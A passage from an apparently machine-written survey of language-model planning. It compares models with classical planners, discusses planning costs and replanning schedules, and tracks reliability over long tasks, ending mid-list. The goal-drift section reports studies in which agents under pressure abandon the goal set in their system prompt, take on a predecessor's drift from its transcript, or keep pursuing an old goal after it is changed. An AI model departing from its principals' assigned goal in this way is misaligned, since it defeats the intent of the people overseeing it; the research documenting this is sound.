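Corrêa and colleagues generated a much harder test of 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's main set. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked the answer. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

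In the 2026 version of the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners and a winner at the 2023 competition, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain each system solved. "Disguised" means that random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | Scorpion Maidu |
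|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
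| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 |

Gemini's advantage comes largely from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. On the standard tasks, Scorpion Maidu leads in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport, and in Rovers it solved nearly twice as many tasks as Gemini. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is also small given that each model had only one attempt. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with the names disguised than without, which is probably chance, since the disguise should make a task harder if it has any effect. Using the best of the study's three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The models also use far more computing power than the planners. It is therefore safer to say that the best model has caught up with classical planners than that it has overtaken them.

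These results still reverse the earlier ones, and the disguised tasks are the strongest evidence of that. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were replaced with random strings. GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so these two models relied more on familiar words.

The disguise did not always hide which domain a task came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example from rules about pushing boxes around a grid. The model may have used strategies for those domains learned in training. But it never identified the other four, and its total there fell only from 141 to 134 with the disguise. In the four domains it recognised, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its score on the disguised tasks.

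### Any valid plan, or the shortest

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so one that sent a truck from Paris to London by way of Madrid would have counted as a success. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

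A Google DeepMind study seems to disagree. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig out certain target blocks and stack them. Each target block was in a different tower, so a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

- shortest plan = 2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

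In one task with 50 blocks, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lay on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. The shortest plan moves those ten blocks out of the way and then moves block 3. Each move takes two steps, so the plan has 22 steps.

In one set of tasks tested by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini solved about 58% and found the shortest plan for only 21%. Some of the tasks it solved with the shortest plan had over 100 target blocks. LAMA, a classical planner that looks for any valid plan, began to fail or give longer plans at around 25 blocks, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini as matching the optimum with near-perfect precision, which is stronger than these figures support.

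These tasks also need very little search. Because no two targets share a tower, a planner can find a shortest plan by clearing each tower in turn and then stacking the targets. Gemini's reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each step of the plan, as we would expect if it followed this procedure. With two targets in each tower, the procedure was no longer the best one. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but only 10% with the shortest plan, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. So the result shows that a model can beat general-purpose search when it knows a good method for the domain, but not that models are good at finding shortest plans in general.

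### Checking actions and judging what is reachable

A total score can hide large differences between the skills that planning requires. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests different parts of planning separately, using eight kinds of question about PDDL tasks, with 130 questions of each kind. The table shows six of these kinds, with examples from the Paris delivery and the percentage of the paper's questions that the fairly small, public-weights model Qwen3.5-27B got right when it reasoned step by step.

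| Kind of question | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Where does "drive, load, unload" fail? | 93.1 |
| Progression | What changes when the truck drives to London? | 76.2 |
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | 39.2 |
| State reachability | What can never become true? | 56.9 |
| Landmarks | What has to be true at some point in every plan? | 53.8 |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | 6.9 |

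Huang and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing to work out how many separate abilities lie behind the scores. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has a difficulty b for each of them:

- P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities for the two abilities, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 0.1. Raising the 0.5 to 0.95 increases that chance only to 0.19.

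One ability mainly affects the first three kinds of question in the table, which are about single actions and their immediate effects. This ability improved greatly with larger models and with step-by-step reasoning. The other ability mainly affects the last three kinds, which are about everything that could or could not happen later. It barely improved with either larger models or step-by-step reasoning, and letting a model keep notes in files as it explored the possibilities didn't help much.

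To find out why Qwen3.5-27B made mistakes, Huang and colleagues gave it a correct and complete list of the reachable states. Its score on state reachability rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mostly because the programs described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly. This suggests the model is better at using a list than making one. But the complete list barely changed the landmark score and raised action reachability only to 10%, so the lack of a list can't fully explain the model's mistakes.

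This is compatible with Gemini's success in the competition domains. Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they say that larger commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 might behave differently. The tasks also differ, because showing that something can never happen requires ruling out every sequence of actions, while finding a plan requires only one that works. In many domains, a model can find one with a reliable routine, such as putting every block on the table.

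Sokoban requires some of both. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a planner has to notice which moves would make the goal unreachable. Gemini does badly there, which fits the idea of a separate weakness. But it also trails in Miconic, where the lift can always go back for a passenger, so other difficulties, such as the length of some plans, must matter too.

### Recognising an impossible goal

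An agent that follows Rao and Georgeff's single-minded strategy drops an impossible goal only if it can tell that the goal is impossible.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld tasks that they had changed so that no plan could reach the goal. The model recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, it recognised only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly called 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

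Older models without this kind of reasoning do worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. Across all prompts and agent designs, the models correctly labelled an impossible task as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts. More than half of the successes outside the agent runs came from a single task, in which a robot had no usable gripper. The same models labelled a solvable task as impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they almost always treated tasks as solvable, whether or not a plan existed.

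The large gains on solvable tasks may have come with gains in recognizing unsolvable ones, but the competition study can't show whether they did, because its prompt told the models to return only a plan and didn't let them answer that none existed.

### Planning in advance and planning while acting

Most of these tests require a whole plan at once. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also ran the models as agents that took one action at a time and could check the current state at any point. An impossible action ended the run, as it might if the agent were moving hospital patients. In principle, this can't be harder than writing a plan in advance, because an agent can write the whole plan first and then carry it out, and the researchers allowed enough steps for that.

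All four models did worse when they acted step by step as agents than when they planned in advance. GPT-4o's best score on solvable tasks fell from 77.5% to 40%. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. Adding a second call to the model to criticise each proposed action didn't help, because the critic had only the same history. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that software, rather than the model, should check actions before they happen, much as in LLM-Modulo.

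The study used models without trained reasoning because the prompting methods it tested were designed for such models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current agents plan, but they show that a model's score for written plans can greatly overstate how well it will act.

### What a formal goal leaves out

VAL can only compare a plan with the files it receives. If the task file lists a road from Paris to London, the delivery plan is valid, even though a real truck would have to take a ferry or a train across the Channel. Someone also has to express what a person wants as a set of facts. This is easy for "the package is in London" and much harder for "an enjoyable weekend in London".

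In LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati and colleagues handle vague goals by having the model help the user fill in missing details. They also separate hard requirements from matters of style. Only the hard requirements need a checker that is always right, and a language model can judge the rest. On a travel-planning benchmark, they wrote automatic checks for budget limits and for common-sense wishes such as a variety of attractions. The best earlier prompting methods had produced acceptable trips with GPT-3.5 only 0.7% of the time, and the checks raised that rate about sixfold. The low final score reflects the limits of GPT-3.5 more than those of the method, but the checks could cover only wishes someone had thought to write down.

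Classical tasks also assume that actions always have the expected results and that nothing changes unless the planner changes it. Neither assumption holds for the Lisbon booking, because a payment can fail and the fare can rise while the agent waits. PlanBench includes a simple version of this problem, in which something unexpected happens partway through a plan and the model has to make a new one. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases, but the prompt described exactly what had changed, whereas a booking agent would first have to notice the change. The goal in a PDDL task is also fixed, so a plan can still count as valid after the user has cancelled the trip.

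Finally, a classical planner is given the full starting state, while an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen has to open cupboards to find the mug. *EvoPlan* (2026) combines a language model with PDDL planning for household tasks in a text game, where the agent has to explore to find the objects it needs. With Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run locally, the system completed 98.5% of 134 unfamiliar tasks within 50 steps. It did equally well when the wording of the goal didn't match the names in the planner's action descriptions. These are excellent results for goals that involve unseen objects. However, the game's simulator gave the planner information about what each object was and what the agent could do with it, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out from its cameras.

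## What planning costs and how to make it cheaper

Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more valid plans than the best classical planner, but it needed far more computing power. Corrêa and colleagues ran the classical planners on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, where they typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved fewer tasks, has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics cards. Corrêa and colleagues report that the language models use orders of magnitude more time and energy than the planners. Gemini also reasoned for longer when random strings replaced the names in a task, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

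An agent may plan many times in one task. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, lists tokens, waiting time, tool calls, interactions with the environment and communication among the resources this can use. Searching before every action lets an agent respond to whatever has just happened, but it takes more computation than a trained policy, which goes straight from what the agent observes to an action. However, the policy is only reliable in situations like those in its training. Most ways to use fewer resources involve doing some of the planning in advance or planning less often.

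### Following an old plan

If a task takes 50 steps and each plan takes 2,000 tokens to write, an agent that plans at every step writes 100,000 planning tokens. If it plans only every ten steps, it writes five plans, or 10,000 tokens.

The agent that plans less often loses nothing if the world stays the same. If something changes, it follows an outdated plan until the next planning step. When the change is equally likely to come after any of the ten steps, the agent takes 4.5 outdated actions on average and nine at worst. In a game, these may only be wasted moves. But suppose the booking agent plans to pay £170 for a fare, which then rises to £230. If it pays before it plans again, it breaks the user's £200 limit, and that one payment could cost more than the 90,000 tokens saved. Checking the price just before paying would prevent the mistake without a new plan.

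*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of usefulness "plan drift". Detailed plans drift faster than general ones. If the fare rises by £10, "find a flight under £200" is still a good plan, but "pay £170 for the morning flight" is not. However, the general plan gives the agent less guidance. Plans also drift faster if the environment changes quickly or if the model that wrote them misunderstood the situation.

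### Training a policy on the results of search

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds of search to choose each movement of its robot arm. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, proposes using the results of such searches to train a fast policy. He calls planning by search Mode-2 and acting directly from a policy Mode-1, so the proposal is to "compile" Mode-2 into Mode-1:

1. The system searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, ǎ₀, …, ǎ_T.
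2. A training algorithm adjusts the policy A to reduce D(ǎ_t, A(s_t)), the difference between the action that search found in state s_t and the one the policy would choose. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), a US engineering college, describe this step.
3. The policy then acts alone, or provides the first guess for a new search, which should finish sooner because it starts closer to a good answer.

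Making 10,000 decisions by search, at 16 seconds each, would take about 44 hours. If a policy trained on those decisions is almost instant, it makes up that time over its first 10,000 decisions, not counting the time spent training it. Compiling search into a policy therefore suits a robot that does similar work every day better than one that faces each task once.

LeCun's slides describe the method without testing it, but some weaknesses follow from the design. The policy copies any mistakes in the world model that guided the search. It is also trained on a limited set of states, so one small error may lead to an unfamiliar state, where another error is likely.

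Compiling can also make the goal less explicit. LeCun writes the policy as A(s), which takes only the state as input. Giving V-JEPA 2-AC a new goal photograph changes its search, but a policy of this form would keep pursuing the old goal until retrained. A designer could add the goal as an input, but the training searches would then have to cover many goals.

Letting the policy act alone also creates a safety problem, because it doesn't compare predicted costs and so LeCun's guardrails no longer influence its choice. Using the policy only as the planner's first guess keeps both the editable goal and the guardrails, but saves less computation.

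### Scoring a strategy without searching

Some language-model agents search by simulating many possible continuations before each decision. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) replaces the simulations with a small value function, a network that estimates the chance of reaching a given outcome. GPT-4 remains the agent, and its weights don't change.

The value function Q(s, a, g) has three inputs: a summary s of what has happened so far, a proposed strategy a, and a possible future g. A cheaper model, GPT-3, converts all three from text into lists of numbers. The value function itself is a network with only two hidden layers.

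It learns from records of agents that need not have been any good. For a persuasion task, Hong and colleagues used 2,500 dialogues in which GPT-3.5 asked a simulated, sceptical donor for up to $2 for charity and got an average of 21 cents. For each moment in a dialogue, the training software picks a later moment at random and treats it as the goal. It then moves the network's estimate towards:

- target for Q(s, a, g) = r(s, g) + γ · V(s′, g)

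Here r is 1 if the goal has already been reached and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the situation after the next step. V estimates the chance of reaching the goal from s′, giving more weight to the better strategies in the records. The discount γ makes later outcomes count for less.

When the agent has to make a decision, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a strategy.
2. It imagines four outcomes, two good and two bad.
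3. The value function estimates the probability of each.
4. GPT-4 reads these estimates and can revise its strategy.

In one dialogue, GPT-4 planned to tell a sceptical donor about the charity's achievements. The value function gave an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that they would remain unconvinced and not donate. GPT-4 then decided to offer financial accountability reports instead.

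Hong and colleagues also tested the method in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In Avalon, the agent knows which players are evil but loses if those players identify it. All the methods in the table below used GPT-4. ReAct reasons before each action without searching, while LATS is a tree search.

| Method | Shopping success (%) | Avalon wins (%) | Average donation ($) |
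|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27 | 21 | 0.54 |
| LATS, 5 simulations | 28 | 22 | 0.52 |
| LATS, 30 simulations | 44 | 38 | 0.78 |
| Value function | 48 | 47 | 0.87 |
| Value function without imagined outcomes | 27 | 25 | 0.53 |

In the last row, GPT-4 received only a single estimate of its overall chance of success, without the imagined outcomes, and nearly all the improvement over ReAct disappeared.

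Search methods designed for one task came closer to the value-function method. Agent Q also succeeded in 48% of the shopping tasks, but it ran on a much weaker model than GPT-4, so its success rate is poor evidence of how the two methods compare. Strategist won 42% of the Avalon games, and with 100 test runs per method, the five-point gap could easily be chance. The value-function method was clearly faster, taking 5 seconds per decision in the shop, compared with 46 for Agent Q, and 6 seconds in Avalon, compared with 62 for Strategist.

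The main limitation is that each new kind of task needs its own value function and its own records. The method also depends on GPT-4 generating the outcomes that matter. If GPT-4's output never includes a declined card, the value function can't evaluate that outcome. Hong and colleagues advise caution in fields such as medical diagnosis for this reason. The estimates can also go out of date if customers start to behave differently from those in the training records.

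### Writing the planner once

A language model can also write a program that does the planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models to write a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions separate a state from the goal. A simple search algorithm then repeatedly takes the state with the lowest estimate from a list, tries every possible action, and adds the resulting states to the list.

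For example, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 for each misplaced block mentioned in the goal, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block under three others adds 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The total can overestimate the number of moves, but it only has to guide the search roughly.

For each domain, the model received the PDDL domain file, two sample tasks, and examples of heuristics for other domains. It wrote 25 candidate heuristics as programs, and software kept the one that solved the most training tasks. With DeepSeek-R1, this took five to seven hours and cost about 77 cents per domain. Solving new tasks then required no further model calls, so the cost spread over 90 test tasks was less than a cent per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash took just over five minutes and cost about 9 cents per domain, but its heuristics solved fewer tasks.

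DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for a standard general-purpose heuristic in the same planner, a slow teaching program written in Python. They still solved more tasks than any of six standard heuristics running in a much faster planner, the best of which solved 324.

In the later study of frontier models, which used the same eight domains, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of the tasks when it wrote every plan itself, compared with 52% when it wrote only the heuristics. The comparison is rough because the individual tasks were different and the model had 25 tries at each heuristic, but writing only the heuristics, which takes less compute, seems to have worked at least as well.

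The search algorithm applies the domain's rules at every step, so a bad heuristic can't produce an invalid plan, but it can waste so much time that the search fails. In the Floortile domain, the search solved only 4 of 90 tasks with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and 10 with the standard one.

In another version, the model writes a complete policy, a program that chooses each action from the current state without searching. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, generated such policies for ten domains. If a program chooses an impossible action, surrounding software replaces it with a random possible one, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. Each program cost about 0.7 cents to generate with DeepSeek-R1.

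The policies solved 563 of 900 test tasks, slightly more than the 557 solved by the classical planner LAMA. They solved every task in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. A policy without search can also loop forever, and some of the delivery plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's, partly because the programs undid their own moves. Chen and colleagues got the best result, 630 tasks, by testing on small problems whether each domain needed a policy alone or a policy combined with search.

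These programs are easier to inspect than a policy stored in a network's weights, and a person can correct a faulty line. But they need a formal description of the domain, which is a serious obstacle for tasks like booking a flight. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) partly avoids the limits of PDDL by describing tasks in Rust, a general-purpose language. In many cases, its heuristics matched leading planners for numerical problems. Someone still has to write down what each action does, though, and the program may fail when an airline changes its booking process.

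### Learning when a plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues start from a simple rule, that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

- benefit = expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the current plan
- cost = tokens + waiting time + instability

Instability is the harm an agent does by changing its plans too often. Paglieri and colleagues model it as k · f · (1 − q), where f is how often the agent plans, q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. At the same planning frequency, plans of quality 0.5 cause five times as much instability as plans of quality 0.9. They use the formula to explain what training should teach the agent to do, but the agent never calculates any of these quantities itself.

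The researchers tested the idea in Crafter, a small survival game similar to Minecraft. Llama-3.3-70B played without extra training and planned on fixed schedules. They also trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to write a plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

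| Model | When it planned | Tokens written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 560 | 0.343 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 11,511 | 0.379 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 38,836 | 0.349 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 878 | 0.298 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chose to | 1,714 | 0.387 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chose to | 10,819 | 0.210 |

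For the 70B model, planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the benefit. In a second test world, where the agent had to find its way through a partly hidden network of points, the agent that always planned doubled back most often. Even the best schedule used about 20 times as many tokens as not planning, for a gain of 0.036. The trained 8B model did slightly better than that schedule with 85% fewer tokens.

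It was hard to teach models to plan only when necessary. When told to do so, they tended to plan either always or never. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage made the planning agent worse than one that never planned. Early attempts to penalise long answers and frequent planning often led agents to stop planning altogether. Even after full training, the agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, according to a language model that judged its games.

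In a later test, penalties on planning tokens made the trained agent write fewer and shorter plans with little effect on its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had absorbed the planning into its weights. Writing less saves money, but a written plan lets a person see what the agent is about to do and give it a different plan. With plans written by a person, the trained agent collected diamonds, which no agent did on its own.

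These experiments used small games and models without trained reasoning. Crafter also pauses while the agent thinks, so slow planning carried no penalty. Robots have to act in real time, and Liu, You and colleagues (2026) found in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* that success rates can hide how slow an agent has become. In a simulated navigation task, their agent always succeeded but missed its 2.5-second deadline in 85.5% of replanning calls. The text it had to read kept growing as it added observations, failures and messages from other agents.

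Their controller, BRACE, allows a new plan only if all of these are true:

- Something has triggered a request, such as a failed action or a hazard.
- At least δ steps have passed since the last planning call.
- At least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed.

Repeated failures can override the two waiting periods, much like the filter override in Bratman's design. BRACE also limits the tokens in each call. A small network removes the tokens that seem least important, but always keeps the start of the text, which states the task, and the most recent part. In the navigation task, this reduced missed deadlines to 4.7% without lowering success.

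Liu and colleagues also tested a harder task with robot arms. BRACE succeeded in 80% of runs, while acting without feedback, keeping the original plan and replanning without a budget all failed. In some settings, however, up to half of BRACE's calls still missed the deadline. The waiting periods can also delay an urgently needed plan, and the small network may remove an important detail.

Language-model agents in text games can save tokens in a similar way. *M-Plan* (2026) gives an agent planning hints only at selected moments. On household tasks with Qwen3-32B, it used nearly 70% fewer tokens per unit of success than HiPlan, which gives guidance at every step.

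In the 50-step example, suppose the agent writes one plan at the start and replaces it after each of three surprises. The four plans take 8,000 tokens. If the agent also uses 50 tokens at every step to check whether the plan still fits, the total is 10,500, about the same as planning every ten steps, but it can respond to a surprise at the next step. This only works if the checks detect the surprise, and the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely looked at the current state.

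## Keeping to the goal over a long task

An agent that replans at the right moments still has to take many actions in a row, and any of them may go wrong. LeCun's argument about tokens applies to these actions too. If each step has a 1% chance of an irreparable error, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

### Whether errors compound

An agent can often notice an error and put it right. If the booking agent searches for flights on 15 May instead of 14 May, it can read the dates in the results and search again. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the agent repairs in time. Over n steps:

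- P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 90% of its errors (r), it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task 37% of the time. Repairing nine errors out of ten lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. It can't undo some errors, such as buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, so it has to catch those before it acts.

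METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. Its study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in this length mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

METR's data are also evidence against the idea that models fail long tasks through random slips. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every attempt at another third. If every step carried the same small risk of error, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of these tasks. GPT-5 seems instead to have lacked something that particular tasks required.

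### How long a task agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March could reflect a change in what they chose.

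METR uses a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software. It pays skilled people to attempt them, uses their typical time t as the measure of difficulty, and fits a curve for each model:

- P(success) = σ(a − b · log t)

The *50% time horizon* is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half. It describes the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

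METR's earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon, meaning the length of task a model can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, was about 110 minutes.

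The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

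A horizon of a week is also hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Some of this gap comes from METR's method. By its own account, its tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and the people it times are new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the code.

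Agents do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

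### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can also fail by working competently towards something other than its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the first controlled test of *goal drift*, an agent's departure from its assigned goal over a long task. A language model managed a fictional firm's share portfolio. The model's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the model received market data and bought or sold shares.

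The simulation then pressured the agent to pursue a competing goal, profit. The agent received news articles praising more profitable rivals and emails from investors complaining about the fund's returns. It also received unrelated technical questions meant to distract it. Once it started buying the wrong shares, it received articles approving of its new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

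Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into shares matching its assigned goal, then:

- drift = φ(baseline) − φ(under pressure), or 0 if this is negative

An agent that invested 90% of its money correctly in the baseline and 30% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.6.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. They drifted from both goals, but gave up profit more readily. Their training may have given them some preference for the environment. Some of what was counted as drift may also be a reasonable reading of a vague order, since a fund manager who takes investors' concerns seriously is not obviously disobeying an instruction to make money.

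A stronger prompt removed that ambiguity by telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore emissions. This reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some extent.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether a subgoal could displace the main goal. In one test, the agent first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Agents that had spent longer on the subgoal drifted more from the main goal afterwards.

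### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted, while all the newer models had zero drift over 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations.

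Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The new model received the original goal and the whole history, and played ten more quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

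This matters in practice because a harness may use a cheap model for routine work before handing the task to a stronger one. Even if the stronger model does well when it starts fresh, it may not do well after reading a bad transcript.

Agents may drift because they give too much weight to competing instructions. To test this, Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for the opposite, without any other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, yet was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini usually followed the user, although its reasoning version resisted inherited drift fairly well. How a model ranks instructions therefore does not reliably predict whether it will drift.

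Imitation fits the results better. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as it began, and 30 quarters of environmental purchases make another quarter of them look like the natural continuation. In Andreas's terms, the model may be inferring who wrote the transcript and continuing as that author. Arike and colleagues also found evidence that models became more likely to match patterns as their contexts grew longer.

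A model can also imitate its own past actions. Menon and colleagues had each agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions, the same test as the Lisbon-to-Porto change in the booking example. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Their goal could be read and edited in the prompt, but their actions followed the history. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched, so reasoning before each action may help a model detect a conflict between its instructions and its earlier behavior.

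Drift can also come from failing to act. In another experiment, agents inherited a fund full of environmental shares from an earlier phase and had to return to profit. Most put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the old ones. The 2026 study scores drift from the current holdings:

- drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total

Suppose the fund starts with $90 million in the wrong shares, and the agent correctly invests another $10 million in each of ten quarters. The fund ends with $100 million in the right shares and $90 million in the wrong ones, a drift score of 0.47. Every purchase served the goal, but nearly half the fund is still invested against it. A booking agent could make the same mistake when a trip changes from Lisbon to Porto, by finding a flight to Porto but not canceling the hotel in Lisbon.

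Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered the patient queue in a hospital emergency department. Only Qwen3 showed noticeable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the task is simpler and only requires sorting patients. In both simulations, the agent had just two goals to choose between and the right action was fairly clear, so the results may not apply to tasks with subtler trade-offs.

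### Declaring a plan and carrying it out

An agent can keep its goal while abandoning the plan it announced. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, to choose one of four kinds of plan before each task:

- **Predefined:** write the whole plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out a step, look at the result and revise the rest.
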